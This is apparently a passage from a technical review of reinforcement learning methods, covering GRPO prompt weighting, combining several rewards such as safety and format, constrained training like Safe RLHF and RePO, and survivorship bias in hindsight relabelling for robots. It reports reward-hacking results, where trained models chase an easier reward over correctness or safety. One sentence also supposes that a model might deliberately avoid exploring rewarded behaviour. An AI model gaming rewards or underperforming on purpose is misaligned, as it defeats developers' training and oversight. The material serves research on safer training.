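| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 39.6 | 40.1 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 48.4 | 50.8 |

These are average accuracies, in per cent, on a set of mathematics tests. The gains weren't concentrated on the hardest tests. Llama-3.1-8B's largest gain over GRPO was on GSM8K, the easiest test, where accuracy rose from 66.3% to 73.0%. It solved almost no AIME problems under any method.

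### Lifting the worst task

The rules so far weight individual prompts by their pass rates. *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) instead weights whole tasks, to raise the score on the worst one. Weighting tasks is closer to protecting a requirement, because people decide what counts as a task.

Giving more weight to tasks with a high training loss fails with GRPO, because the loss can be zero both when the model fails every prompt and when it solves every prompt. Ramesh and colleagues instead use the average reward, and raise the weight of any task that scores below the current weighted average. On its own, this rule put nearly all the weight on one task at a time, so they also consider how fast the model is improving on each task. A setting, λ, controls how much the reward matters relative to the improvement.

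The weights alone are not enough, because tasks differ in how many zero-variance groups they produce. A task with half the weight might supply far less than half of the useful groups. MT-GRPO sets a quota of useful groups for each task and samples more prompts from tasks that often produce zero-variance groups. It keeps sampling until it fills the quotas or reaches a limit.

They tested MT-GRPO on Qwen2.5-3B with nine tasks (three kinds of puzzle at three difficulty levels). At the setting that most favoured the worst task, accuracy on that task was 16 percentage points higher than with GRPO and 6 points higher than with DAPO, but average accuracy was lower. With a larger model and a mixture of mathematics, science questions and pattern puzzles, MT-GRPO's worst-task accuracy was 12.6 points above DAPO's. It reached DAPO's final level of 25% in 5.5 hours of training, while DAPO took 13.3 hours.

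If developers made admitting ignorance a separate task with a reliable checker, this method would give it more weight whenever its score fell behind the others. But the weight depends on the score, not on importance, so a refusal task at 99% would lose weight to a puzzle task at 30%. A task the model never solved would keep gaining weight because its reward would stay low and not improve, yet it would produce no updates. Ramesh and colleagues note that their method protects only tasks in the training mixture.

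### How tuning changes which method looks best

Koyluoglu compares several ways of choosing prompts, including a new one, the Thompson-sampled curriculum (TSC). Before training, TSC sorts problems into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the model got right. It then estimates how much each bin's rewards currently vary and draws most prompts from the bins with the most variation, while occasionally returning to the others. Unlike DAPO, it chooses prompts before generating any answers.

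The table shows accuracy on 500 held-out problems for models trained with eight prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt. The untrained model scored 37.5%.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Rollouts per step |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 40.2 | 64 |
| Removing problems solved 0 or 8 times, once before training | 41.2 | 64 |
| TSC | 42.3 | 64 |
| DAPO | 42.5 | 137 |

The ranking of TSC and random selection depends heavily on tuning. Koyluoglu ran the two methods 168 times in all, with ten batch shapes and at least three learning rates for each. TSC's average advantage was 0.26 points when both methods used one common learning rate, 1.31 points when both used another, and 0.64 points when each used its best. The ranking also changed with batch shape: random selection was ahead by 0.33 points with four prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt, while TSC was ahead by 2.07 points with 32 prompts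 and four rollouts per prompt.

This is a reason to be cautious about small differences elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues, for example, used a single learning rate for each method, and most of DARO's advantages over DAPO are about one point or less. Koyluoglu's estimates are also uncertain, since most settings had two runs. Doubling the size of the trainable add-on to the model cut TSC's advantage at one batch shape from 2.01 points to 0.48.

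Tuning does not change the result for problems the model cannot solve. Koyluoglu writes, "No sampler can create a gradient on a prompt with p = 0." TSC therefore draws almost nothing from the never-solved bin, which holds about a third of the problems. Its gains came from making the model more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time. The model solved 15.1% of held-out problems in all 16 attempts, against 14.2% with random selection, but the share it solved at least once was no higher.

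Avoiding these problems makes sense when each rollout costs money, but some may become solvable as the model improves. Koyluoglu cites an experiment with search agents in which about 20% of queries moved from uniform to mixed rewards during training. TSC can detect such a change because it never removes a bin. At the other extreme, a method called SPaCe favours groups of problems with low rewards. In Koyluoglu's test, the untrained model had never solved 54% of the problems SPaCe selected, and 54% of SPaCe's groups had zero variance.

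### Adding information when the pass rate is zero

DAPO, DARO, TSC, MT-GRPO and the objectives based on one success in k tries help only when the model occasionally succeeds, meaning p is above zero. The asymmetric rules can push a model away from its mistakes without any successes, but they can't supply a correct answer. For a problem the model can't solve, training needs outside information. The guided version of rejection sampling provides it by revealing the first steps of a solution.

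*I-SDPO* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds self-distillation to GRPO only when every rollout in a group fails, which leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from. A second copy of the model sees the correct solution and rates each word of the failed attempts, and the model learns to match those ratings. If any rollout succeeds, the whole group goes to GRPO as usual. For G independent rollouts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of using the second copy is (1−p)^G, which falls automatically as the model improves.

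On science questions from four fields, average accuracy was 70.3%, compared with 56.7% for GRPO. Zhang, Ma and colleagues limit the help because the second copy may be biased toward one style of solution when others are equally good, and continuing to imitate it could then hold the model back. Their method requires a correct solution for each problem. Without one, a group of attempts that are all wrong falls back to GRPO and produces no update.

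*Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses less outside information. When every answer in a group is wrong, the method lists those answers in the prompt, instructs the model to avoid them, and lets it try again. Any successes replace some of the failures in the training group. The only outside information in the hint is the checker's verdict on the earlier attempts. Averaged over six mathematics tests, Qwen3-8B-Base trained this way solved 5.0 percentage points more problems on the first attempt than when trained with GRPO. The model must still sometimes succeed with the hint, and excluding a few wrong answers helps less when many other wrong answers are possible.

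These methods treat repeated failure as a lack of ability, but a model might also deliberately avoid exploring behaviour that training would reward.

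## Several requirements rewarded together

When one answer has to meet several requirements, the simplest approach is to score each requirement, multiply each score by a weight that reflects its importance, and add the results. GRPO then treats the total as an ordinary reward. But GRPO also rescales the rewards within each group, which can cancel a large weight meant to protect safety.

### A weight of ten that has no effect

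Suppose a model answers a harmful request eight times. A safe answer earns 10 points and the right format earns 1. None of the eight answers is safe and four have the right format, so four rewards are 1 and four are 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The advantage, which is the reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, is therefore

(1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 for the four formatted answers, and (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1 for the rest.

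Raising the safety weight to 1,000 does not change the advantages, because no answer earns the safety reward. Lowering the format weight to 0.01 does not change them either. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards both shrink to 0.005, so the advantages are still +1 and −1. In both cases, training makes four unsafe answers more probable because they are well formatted.

The weight matters once one answer is safe. If one of the badly formatted answers had been a refusal, its advantage would be +2.62, and the four formatted answers would get −0.24 each. But at a pass rate of 2%, 85% of groups contain no safe answer. Over many groups like these, the formatted, unsafe answers would receive about eight times as much total advantage as the safe ones, even though safety has ten times the weight of formatting.

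### Why the easier reward tends to win

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. In their simplified setting, a model chooses among an answer aimed at the easy reward, one aimed at the hard reward, and one that earns nothing. The answer aimed at the easy reward always earns it, and also earns the hard reward with probability η. The answer aimed at the hard reward earns both rewards with probability η. If it doesn't earn both, it earns the hard reward alone with probability ρ and nothing with probability 1 − ρ.

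If the two rewards have equal weight, the easy-reward answer earns more on average, by

(1 − η)(1 − ρ).

For example, with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the easy-reward answer earns 1.10 and the hard-reward answer earns 1.01. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average update then drives the model towards always giving the easy-reward answer, regardless of how often it gave each answer at first. In one calculation, the model initially chose the hard-reward answer nine times as often as the easy-reward one, but still settled on the easy-reward answer after about 10,000 updates. The proof covers any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for meeting just one of them, provided that η and ρ are below 1.

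Unequal weights help only if the model succeeds at the hard requirement fairly often. Li and colleagues calculated how large the easy reward's weight could be, relative to the hard one's, when no answer can earn both. With ρ = 0.7, the limit was 0.88. With ρ = 0.3, it was 0.21 for a model that started out mostly aiming at the hard reward. For a model that started out mostly aiming at the easy reward, even 0.001 was too much. With ρ = 0.2, 0.001 was too much from either starting point. The limit shrinks because groups without a hard success become more common as ρ falls, so the cancellation in the worked example happens more often.

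They also trained Qwen3 models on mathematics problems with a second reward alongside correctness. One version rewarded answers shorter than 200 tokens. The other rewarded negative final answers, which is a deliberately flawed signal because only about 5% of the correct answers are negative. The table gives the percentage of held-out problems that each model solved at least once in four attempts.

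| Reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answers, 1.7B | Negative answers, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 63.4 | 48.1 | 63.4 |
| Equal weights | 13.8 | 22.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 90% correctness, 10% second reward | 20.2 | 21.3 | 4.0 | 61.6 |
| Second reward only for correct answers | 45.3 | 58.1 | 49.4 | 63.2 |

With equal weights and the brevity reward, the 4B model's average answer shrank from 497 tokens before training to 9, enough for a guess but not for any working. Short correct solutions existed, so the two requirements were compatible. The 90–10 weighting prevented the collapse in only one of the four cases, the 4B model with negative answers. It did not prevent it in the 1.7B model with negative answers, so a weight developers tune on one model may fail on another.

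### Normalising each reward separately

Adding rewards before rescaling also loses information. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, give the example of two rollouts and two rewards worth one point each. If one rollout earns nothing and the other earns 1, GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the other earns 2, by meeting both requirements, the advantages are exactly the same. (These figures use a slightly different formula for the standard deviation.)

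Their method, GDPO, rescales each reward within the group first and adds the results afterwards:

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …,

where A₁ is the advantage calculated from the first reward alone, and so on. The answer that meets both requirements now gets +1.41 and the answer that meets one gets +0.71. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger.

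In the worked group, the safety advantages are all zero and the format advantages are still +1 and −1. A lone safe answer in another group in the batch would have a safety advantage of 2.65, which the weight of ten raises to 26.5. The final step divides the advantages in both groups by the same number, so GDPO preserves the weight as long as some group in the batch contains a safe answer. If none does, the final step cancels the weight again.

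Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on competition mathematics with one reward for correctness and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Under both GRPO and GDPO, the models earned almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness recovered more under GDPO. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small reasoning model, solved 29.8% of AIME problems before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. The share of its answers over the limit fell from 91.5% to 10.8% with GRPO and 6.5% with GDPO.

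All three models scored lower on AIME after training with either method, although some gained on easier tests. Part of the drop may come from shorter reasoning rather than from a fault in how the rewards were combined.

Another possible fix is to leave out the division by the standard deviation, so that a small weight stays small. Liu and colleagues tried this on a task in which a model calls software tools, with equal weights for correctness and format. The model learned to choose tools about as well as with GRPO but never produced the right format. GDPO reached 80.7% on format, compared with 76.3% for GRPO.

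### Paying for the easy requirement only when the hard one is met

Changing the weights did not reliably prioritize correctness. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. The share of AIME answers over the length limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at length weights of 0.75 and 0.5, and rose clearly only at 0.25. They suggest that when one reward is much easier than another, the weights must differ enough to offset the difference in difficulty, and that even then the model may optimize for the easier one.

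Conditioning, which gives an answer the length reward only if it is correct, worked better. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B, in per cent.

| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over the limit | MATH accuracy | MATH answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 85.6 | 93.6 | 26.0 |
| GRPO | 50.2 | 2.1 | 94.1 | 0.5 |
| GDPO | 53.1 | 0.2 | 93.9 | 0.1 |
| GRPO, conditioned length reward | 53.3 | 29.2 | 93.2 | 2.7 |
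| GDPO, conditioned length reward | 57.7 | 12.3 | 93.9 | 1.4 |

Only GDPO with conditioning improved on the original AIME score, but it allowed more long answers than plain GDPO. Conditioning barely changed accuracy on MATH, where the model was already correct more than 90% of the time. Conditioning also made the effect of the weights more predictable, because lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of long answers.

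The last row of the earlier table, on brevity and negative answers, also shows conditioning. Li and colleagues give 0 for a wrong answer, 0.5 for a correct one and 1 for a correct one that also earns the second reward. They also tested a stricter rule that rewards an answer only when it meets both requirements. Under that rule, with the brevity reward, the 4B model solved 21.9% of problems, no better than with equal weights. The stricter rule gives full marks to a lucky short guess and nothing to a correct long solution.

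With conditioning, an answer earns the format point only if it is safe. All eight rewards in the worked group are then zero, so the group produces no update. The model no longer learns to format unsafe answers, but it doesn't learn to refuse either. The proof by Li and colleagues has the same limit. With conditioning, the average update leads to the hard-reward answer for any ρ above zero, but if no answer ever earns the hard reward, the model doesn't change. Conditioning therefore needs to be combined with the methods that supply outside information, such as a worked solution or an example refusal.

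Someone must also decide which requirement comes first. Li and colleagues train the model briefly on each reward alone, then give priority to the reward that changes its output least. This method put correctness first in every experiment, but it could rank safety too low. In their simplified setting, the change is −ln q, where q is the initial probability of the rewarded kind of answer. If 2% of the model's initial answers are safe and 50% are well formatted, the change is 3.9 for safety and 0.7 for format. Format would then come first, and an answer would earn credit for safety only if it was well formatted. Developers who know that safety matters more can avoid this by setting the order themselves.

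Adding a reward for one requirement does not always worsen performance on another. When Liu and colleagues added a reward for code that runs without errors, the share of faulty programs on CodeContests, a set of programming problems, fell from 13.2% to 2.5% under GDPO. The proportion of tests passed barely changed, from 65.8% to 65.6%.

### Reducing the weight on nearly mastered requirements

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, adjust the weights during training. They start from GDPO and multiply each weight w by a factor that shrinks as the model approaches the maximum reward:

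w × (1 − s)^γ,

where s is the average reward in the batch as a fraction of its possible range, and γ controls the strength of the effect. With γ = 0.75, a format reward at 95% of its maximum keeps 11% of its weight, while a correctness reward at 30% keeps 77%.

The gains over GDPO were modest. Accuracy rose in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics tests, by up to five percentage points, but the share of answers over the length limit also rose in 10 of them. That share never exceeded 1.7%. In another experiment, average accuracy rose from 22.8% to 26.6% and average length from 333 to 459 tokens. On four coding benchmarks, the proportion of tests passed rose on three and fell on one, and faulty programs became more common on three. Each comparison used a single training run per method, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

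Like MT-GRPO, this method can give weight to a requirement the model never meets and take weight from one it usually meets. A refusal requirement that the model meets 99% of the time would keep only 3% of its weight at γ = 0.75. Developers could compensate with a larger w, but Wang and colleagues note that nothing in the method forces a model to preserve what it has learned.

### Raising a weight while the model breaks a limit

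Lagrange multipliers let developers set a threshold for each requirement. Each multiplier is a weight that rises while the model misses the threshold and falls once the model meets it. For example, if the limit on unsafe answers is 1%, the penalty keeps growing for a model at 3%, whereas the saturation rule would give this requirement little weight because 97% of the answers are already safe.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) brought the technique to reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which people's judgements of answers train a separate model that supplies the rewards. Safe RLHF collects judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness separately and trains a model on each, giving a reward R and a cost C. The aim is to maximise average reward while keeping average cost at or below a limit d. Training does this by maximising the average of

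R − λ(C − d),

where λ is the multiplier. It raises λ when a moving average of the cost is above d, and lowers λ, to no less than zero, when the average is below.

Combining multipliers with GRPO brings back the rescaling problem. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) show that adding rewards and costs before rescaling distorts the multipliers, because changing one alters the effective weight of all the others. They instead rescale each reward and cost before adding them, as GDPO does, but skip GDPO's final rescaling across the batch. Their weights always add up to 1, so when one multiplier grows, the other rewards and costs get less weight.

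Suppose the safety multiplier in the worked group has grown to 0.99, leaving 0.01 for format. All eight answers are unsafe, so they receive the same safety reward. If the method adds the rewards before rescaling, the formatted answers still have an advantage of +1. If it rescales each reward first, their advantage is +0.01, and the misleading update nearly disappears. Either way, the model cannot learn to refuse from this group.

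Girgis and colleagues tested the method on simulated driving, with limits on collisions, leaving the drivable area, and driving in the wrong direction. They required the model to respect each limit 99% of the time. The table covers ordinary driving scenes. Progress measures how far the car gets along its route, and the overall score is zero for any scene with a serious violation.

| Training | Stayed in drivable area (%) | No at-fault collision (%) | Progress | Overall score |
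|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78.9 | 95.3 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Equal weights, added first | 62.5 | 89.1 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Equal weights, rescaled first | 66.1 | 90.8 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Overall score as the reward | 80.0 | 89.7 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Multipliers, added first | 88.7 | 95.5 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Multipliers, rescaled first | 92.8 | 95.7 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

With equal weights, the model drove further but less safely, so progress crowded out a physical safety requirement. Using the overall score as the reward did little better, probably because a single violation reduces the reward to zero and leaves the model with little to learn from. Multipliers reversed most of the decline in safety but reduced progress somewhat, and the model still fell short of the 99% target on both measures in the table.

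The choice of which requirement to constrain matters as much as the method. On GSM8K, Girgis and colleagues constrained correctness and format and made brevity the main reward. Their 7B model solved 88.7% of problems, compared with 76.8% under GDPO, though its answers were twice as long. Li and colleagues did the opposite, requiring at least half of the answers to earn the easy reward. The multiplier on that constraint fell to zero within about 20 steps of the model meeting the target, which left correctness as the only reward. Even so, when the easy reward was for brevity, the 4B model still gave nine-token answers at the end of training and solved 22.2% of problems.

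### Averages that hide unsafe answers

Li, Liu, Wang and their colleagues rewarded language models for correctness, length, format or working code. Girgis and colleagues also rewarded physical safety on simulated roads. None of these experiments rewarded refusals, so they show how crowding out works but not how often it affects refusals in practice. The evidence on harmful requests comes from Safe RLHF and its successors, and it raises a different problem, the use of an average.

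Safe RLHF sets a limit on average harm but does not guarantee that the trained model will stay within it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a guarantee that holds with high probability. But a model whose average harm is below the limit can still give many harmful answers.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model answers two prompts with costs of −10 and +5, where any cost above zero means unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though half of its answers are unsafe. In practice, they found a model that met the limit while nearly half of its answers were unsafe, and further training against the average cost did not make it safer.

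The paper's method, RePO, replaces the cost C with max(C, 0), so a very safe answer can no longer offset an unsafe one. The paper compares RePO with Safe RLHF on two small models, using the same cost model to judge the answers.

| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0 |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1 |
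| Llama3.2-3B | Initial fine-tuning only | 7.51 | 41.6 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7 |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5 |

After Safe RLHF, Llama3.2-3B was well within the limit on average, yet almost a quarter of its answers were unsafe. RePO also scored higher than Safe RLHF on helpfulness for both models. The cost model used to measure safety also guided the training, so these safety rates may be too favourable. GPT-4, used as an independent judge on a different mix of prompts, rated fewer answers safe but gave the same ranking. For Llama3.2-3B, it rated 45.9% of answers safe after Safe RLHF and 68.6% after RePO.

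Girgis and colleagues count each violation as 1 and each safe answer as 0, which also stops very safe answers from offsetting unsafe ones. Violations can still concentrate on a few prompts, however. A model that always gives unsafe answers to the same 10 of 1,000 prompts, and safe answers to the rest, has a violation rate of 1%. If those 10 are the most dangerous requests, that rate is a poor measure of safety.

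In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) address this by giving each training example its own multiplier, which grows while the model violates that example's constraint. In their safety task, the probability of refusing must be above one threshold for each harmful request and, to guard against over-refusal, below another for each harmless one. They report that this reduced the most serious violations while largely preserving performance. The training is supervised on data that include the refusals, so a model can learn to refuse a request it would never have refused on its own. With GRPO, neither conditioning nor a larger multiplier can achieve this.

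A strict constraint on every example can be impossible to satisfy, for instance when some examples have the wrong label. Hounie and colleagues therefore let training loosen individual constraints, subject to a penalty that the developers set. A low penalty would allow the largest exceptions on examples where the constraint conflicts most with the main objective, and these may include the hard requests the constraint was meant to protect.

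## Hindsight relabelling in robots that face risk

In the driving experiments, every collision counted against the model. Hindsight relabelling instead turns a run that missed its goal into a success at another goal. If a hazard caused the miss, the relabelled data can make the hazard look safer than it is.

### How a missed goal becomes a success

Hindsight Experience Replay (HER) builds on algorithms that learn from stored experience. These algorithms estimate the value of each action, meaning the total reward the robot can expect after taking it, given its current state and its goal. In the version that Andrychowicz and colleagues tested on a robot arm, the reward is −1 for every step at which the goal is unmet and 0 otherwise. Training repeats five steps:

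1. Choose a starting state and a goal, such as a target position for a box.
2. Run the robot with that goal and record each state, action and next state.
3. Store the run with the original goal and the rewards it earned.
4. Pick one or more goals that the run did reach, recalculate the rewards for them, and store these copies too.
5. Draw a random batch from everything in storage and update the value estimates and the robot's policy.

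Relabelling makes sense because the goal affects which actions the robot chooses, but not how the box responds to a push.

HER helps most when rewards are rare. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a simulated arm to push a box, slide a puck, and pick up a box and place it. An untrained arm almost never gets the box to the target, so nearly every stored step has a reward of −1 and the algorithm can't distinguish good actions from bad ones. The relabelled copies, however, always contain a success. DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous movements, solved none of the tasks on its own. With a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, it made some progress, but only on sliding. With HER, it solved all three tasks almost perfectly.

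Rewarding the arm for getting the box closer to the target failed in every version tested, with or without HER. In some experiments the arm learned not to touch the box at all, probably because a clumsy push in the wrong direction reduced its reward.

As in the bit-flipping task, the practice goals become harder on their own. At first the arm barely moves the box, so the relabelled goals are close to the starting position. As the policy improves, the box travels further, and *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) notes that the relabelled goals get closer to the intended ones.

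The best results came from relabelling each step with states the robot reached later in the same run, using four or eight relabelled copies for each original. With eight copies, only one-ninth of the data still has its original goal, and performance fell beyond eight because that share became too small.

### How survivors hide a hazard

When a random event can stop a robot on its way to a goal, HER relabels a run with that goal only if the robot got there, so it leaves out the runs that the event stopped. Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, call this survivorship bias. They demonstrate it on a small grid with two routes to a goal. The short route crosses a square that has a 75% chance of stopping the robot, and the longer route is safe.

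A simplified calculation shows how the bias arises. Suppose 100 runs take the short route to a goal just beyond the hazard. On average, 25 reach the goal and 75 stop at the hazard. HER then makes eight copies of each run, relabelled with the place where it ended. The 75 stopped runs become 600 successes at reaching the hazardous square, and the 25 arrivals add 200 successes at reaching the goal. The table shows all the examples labelled with the goal beyond the hazard.

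| Examples | Robot crossed | Robot stopped | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original goal | 25 | 75 | 25% |
| Relabelled | 200 | 0 | 100% |
| Together | 225 | 75 | 75% |

The hazard now appears to stop the robot 25% of the time instead of 75%. With four copies per run, the apparent success rate would be 62.5%.

This is enough to change the robot's choice of route. In the grid experiment, each step of delay reduced the value of a reward by 17.5%. If arriving earns a reward of 1, the short route is worth taking at the true success rate only if it saves at least eight steps, but at the apparent rate saving two is enough. Schramm and colleagues found that HER learned to take the short route, while ordinary Q-learning, which uses only the original goals, learned to take the safe route and succeeded more often.

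The training tasks included the hazard, and the robot met it often. Collecting more runs of the same kind would not help, because even 10,000 runs would give the same apparent success rate of 75%. The failures are stored, but most of their copies are labelled as successes at other goals.

### Red lights, random jumps and wind

Schramm and colleagues also trained a simulated car to pass a traffic light. The light was green for one second, yellow for one and red for four, starting at a random point in the cycle, so it was red two-thirds of the time. The car trained with HER learned to run the red light, while the car trained with USHER, their corrected version of HER, waited and reached its goal more often.

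*Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) gives an even simpler example, an imagined action that sends the robot to a random place and ends the run. Hindsight relabelling makes this action look like a perfect way to reach wherever the robot landed. The researchers, several of whom had developed HER, wrote that they had not noticed the problem in practice.

In *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, Blier and Ollivier (2021) built an example with a "freeze" action that moves the agent to a random place and holds it there for the rest of the run. They proved that hindsight experience replay (HER) overestimates the value of freezing from every state and for every goal. In their simulation, an agent trained with HER learned to choose the freeze action every time.

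The overestimate can be very large. Suppose there are 1,000 possible places, each equally often the goal, and the agent always freezes. It reaches its goal 0.1% of the time, but with eight relabelled copies per run, about 89% of the examples for any given goal show a success. Schramm and colleagues repeated the experiment in a similar environment, where the agent trained with HER again always froze and the one trained with USHER learned to reach the goal.

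The bias also affects less artificial tasks. One simulated robot had to throw a ball to a target, with a 50% chance of wind that could blow the ball off course. HER and USHER learned equally fast at first, but HER levelled off at 55% success, while USHER reached 75%. In another task, a wheeled robot could take a short route that was sometimes blocked. In simulation, HER succeeded about 50% of the time and USHER nearly always. The HER robot kept driving into the obstacle, while the USHER robot hit it once and then went around.

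On a physical version of the wheeled robot, HER reached 4 of 10 goals and USHER reached 6, but ten attempts are too few to show a reliable difference. Schramm and colleagues replayed action sequences from the simulation instead of letting the robot react, which may explain why USHER did worse than in simulation.

### Where HER is unbiased

Blier and Ollivier also proved that HER has no such bias in a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. Each action can lead to only one next state, so selecting runs by their outcome can't distort how often that state follows. This helps to explain HER's success with simulated robot arms. On three tasks with such arms, USHER, which corrects for the bias, performed about as well as HER.

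The proof assumes that the robot can reach every target from every starting state. A trap that the robot can't escape breaks this assumption, even if nothing about the trap is random. The theorem therefore doesn't cover some of the environments where safety matters most.

*USHER* includes a corollary that locates the bias in random environments more precisely. It covers a version of HER whose value estimate depends on two goals, the one the robot was pursuing and the one used to calculate the reward. When goals are points in a continuous space, a robot has essentially no chance of stopping exactly where it was aiming. The two goals therefore match only in the original, unrelabelled data, where failures appear at their true rate.

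With unlimited data and exact estimates, the values for these matching goals, which the robot acts on, would be correct. Only examples in which the goals differ would be biased. In practice, a single neural network estimates all the values, so errors in the relabelled examples can spread to the rest. Schramm and colleagues warn that removing the error this way could take an unacceptable amount of data. The corollary does not cover the grid calculation above because there the robot can land on the exact square it was aiming for.

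### Changing the size of the rewards

ARCHER, one of the earliest corrections, gives real and relabelled experience separate weights. If r is the usual reward, the method uses

λᵣ × r for the original goal and λₕ × r for a relabelled goal.

Lanka and Wu (2018), in *ARCHER*, choose the weights so that relabelled rewards are numerically higher than real ones. If the reward is −1 per step, for example, they might use λᵣ = 1 and λₕ = 0.5, which halves the penalty on relabelled runs.

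ARCHER addresses a different bias. A robot that had really been pursuing the new goal might not have taken the recorded actions, so a relabelled run may be less typical of the robot's behaviour than it appears. Giving relabelled runs higher rewards pushes the policy towards those actions. ARCHER was tested on two simulated tasks, reaching for a target and flicking a spinner, neither of which included a hazard. It learned faster than HER, though HER sometimes caught up, and reversing the reward weights slowed learning.

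In the grid example, ARCHER would not correct the robot's choice if the reward were 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise. The weights would scale the values of both routes by the same factor, so the short one would still look better. With penalties of −1 per step, the weights could make the robot somewhat more cautious, because runs stopped by the hazard count as failures only under their original goal, and the weights make the penalties under that goal relatively larger. This would be a side effect, since the weights contain no information about how dangerous the hazard is.

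The mismatch that concerned Lanka and Wu is hard to correct exactly over long runs. The correction requires a ratio for each step, the action's probability under the new goal divided by its probability under the original goal, and multiplies these ratios together. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which relabels robot runs with new language instructions, measured these products. The median was 1.9 × 10⁻¹², and 16.6% were so small that the computer rounded them to zero. The method therefore uses only the current step's ratio, which has a median of 0.94, but this introduces some bias.

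### Restoring the missing failures

USHER instead estimates how much relabelling has distorted the apparent outcome of each action. It multiplies each example's contribution to training by the weight

W = F(g | s, a) / [α F(g | s, a) + (1 − α) F(g | s′)].

Here F(g | s, a) is the probability that relabelling will pick goal g after the robot takes action a in state s. F(g | s′) is the same probability once the next state, s′, is known. The number α is the share of goals that the method draws at random from all possible goals, regardless of what happened in the run. (Both probabilities also depend on the goal the robot was pursuing and the number of steps left.)

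The weight is low if the outcome made the goal more likely to be picked, and high if the outcome made it less likely. The random goals are essential because weighting cannot make up for failures that never appear in the data.

Take the hazardous square again, with α = ½, and leave aside the examples that keep their original goal. Before the robot steps onto the square, the probability that relabelling will pick the goal beyond it is 0.25. This rises to 1 if the robot crosses and falls to 0 if it stops. The weights are

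0.25 / (0.125 + 0.5) = 0.4 for a crossing, and 0.25 / (0.125 + 0) = 2 for a stop.

Half of the examples have random goals, and 25% of these are crossings. The other half are relabelled, and all of these are crossings. Overall, 62.5% of examples are crossings and 37.5% are stops. Multiplying these shares by their weights gives 0.625 × 0.4 = 0.25 and 0.375 × 2 = 0.75, which are the true probabilities of crossing and stopping.

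The main drawback is noisier training. A weight can be as large as 1/α, so with α = 0.01 a single failure could count 100 times. Plappert and colleagues had warned that this kind of weighting would probably make training too erratic. Schramm and colleagues therefore limit the weights, and they got the best performance with limits of about 0.77 and 1.3. In the example, those limits would leave the apparent success rate at about 50%, still double the true rate. Limits of 0.5 and 2 would lower it to 29%.

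USHER also has to learn the probabilities F and needs about 2.5 times as many neural network evaluations per update as HER. In these experiments, simulating the robot took most of the time, so the extra computation mattered little. The proof that the weights remove the bias assumes that the robot's state contains everything relevant to what happens next. The throwing task violated this assumption because the wind was fixed at the start of each throw and hidden from the robot. On this task, USHER underestimated its rewards but still outperformed HER.

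Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GCHR*, object that corrections such as USHER need extra networks or planning, which can make training unstable and increase the compute it requires. Their method keeps HER's relabelling and adds a term that encourages the robot to repeat actions that reached a relabelled goal. In an environment with hazards, those actions would include risky crossings that succeeded by luck.

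After each step, Blier and Ollivier's δ-DQN raises the value for the goal the robot has just reached, then updates the value for another goal drawn independently of the run. The method avoids choosing goals by outcome and is unbiased in random environments, but its updates are noisier than HER's. δ-DQN failed to learn the box-pushing task, which HER solved.

### Learning from failures as well as successes

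More recent methods keep some runs labelled as failures to reach the original goal. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) criticises methods that only imitate relabelled runs, because they ignore the evidence that the recorded actions did not achieve that goal. Its method uses this evidence as negative feedback. The benefit may depend on the amount of data. In a small experiment, *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (2022) found that labelling some states as failures reduced bias but increased noise, which made policies worse with little data and better with plenty.

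*SWAP* (2026), a method for keeping humanoid robots from colliding with obstacles, trains its value estimates on both safe runs and collisions. A simulator generates the runs and labels each one. A 10% collision ratio gave the highest success rate. Too many collision examples may leave too little variety in the behaviour the robot can learn from.

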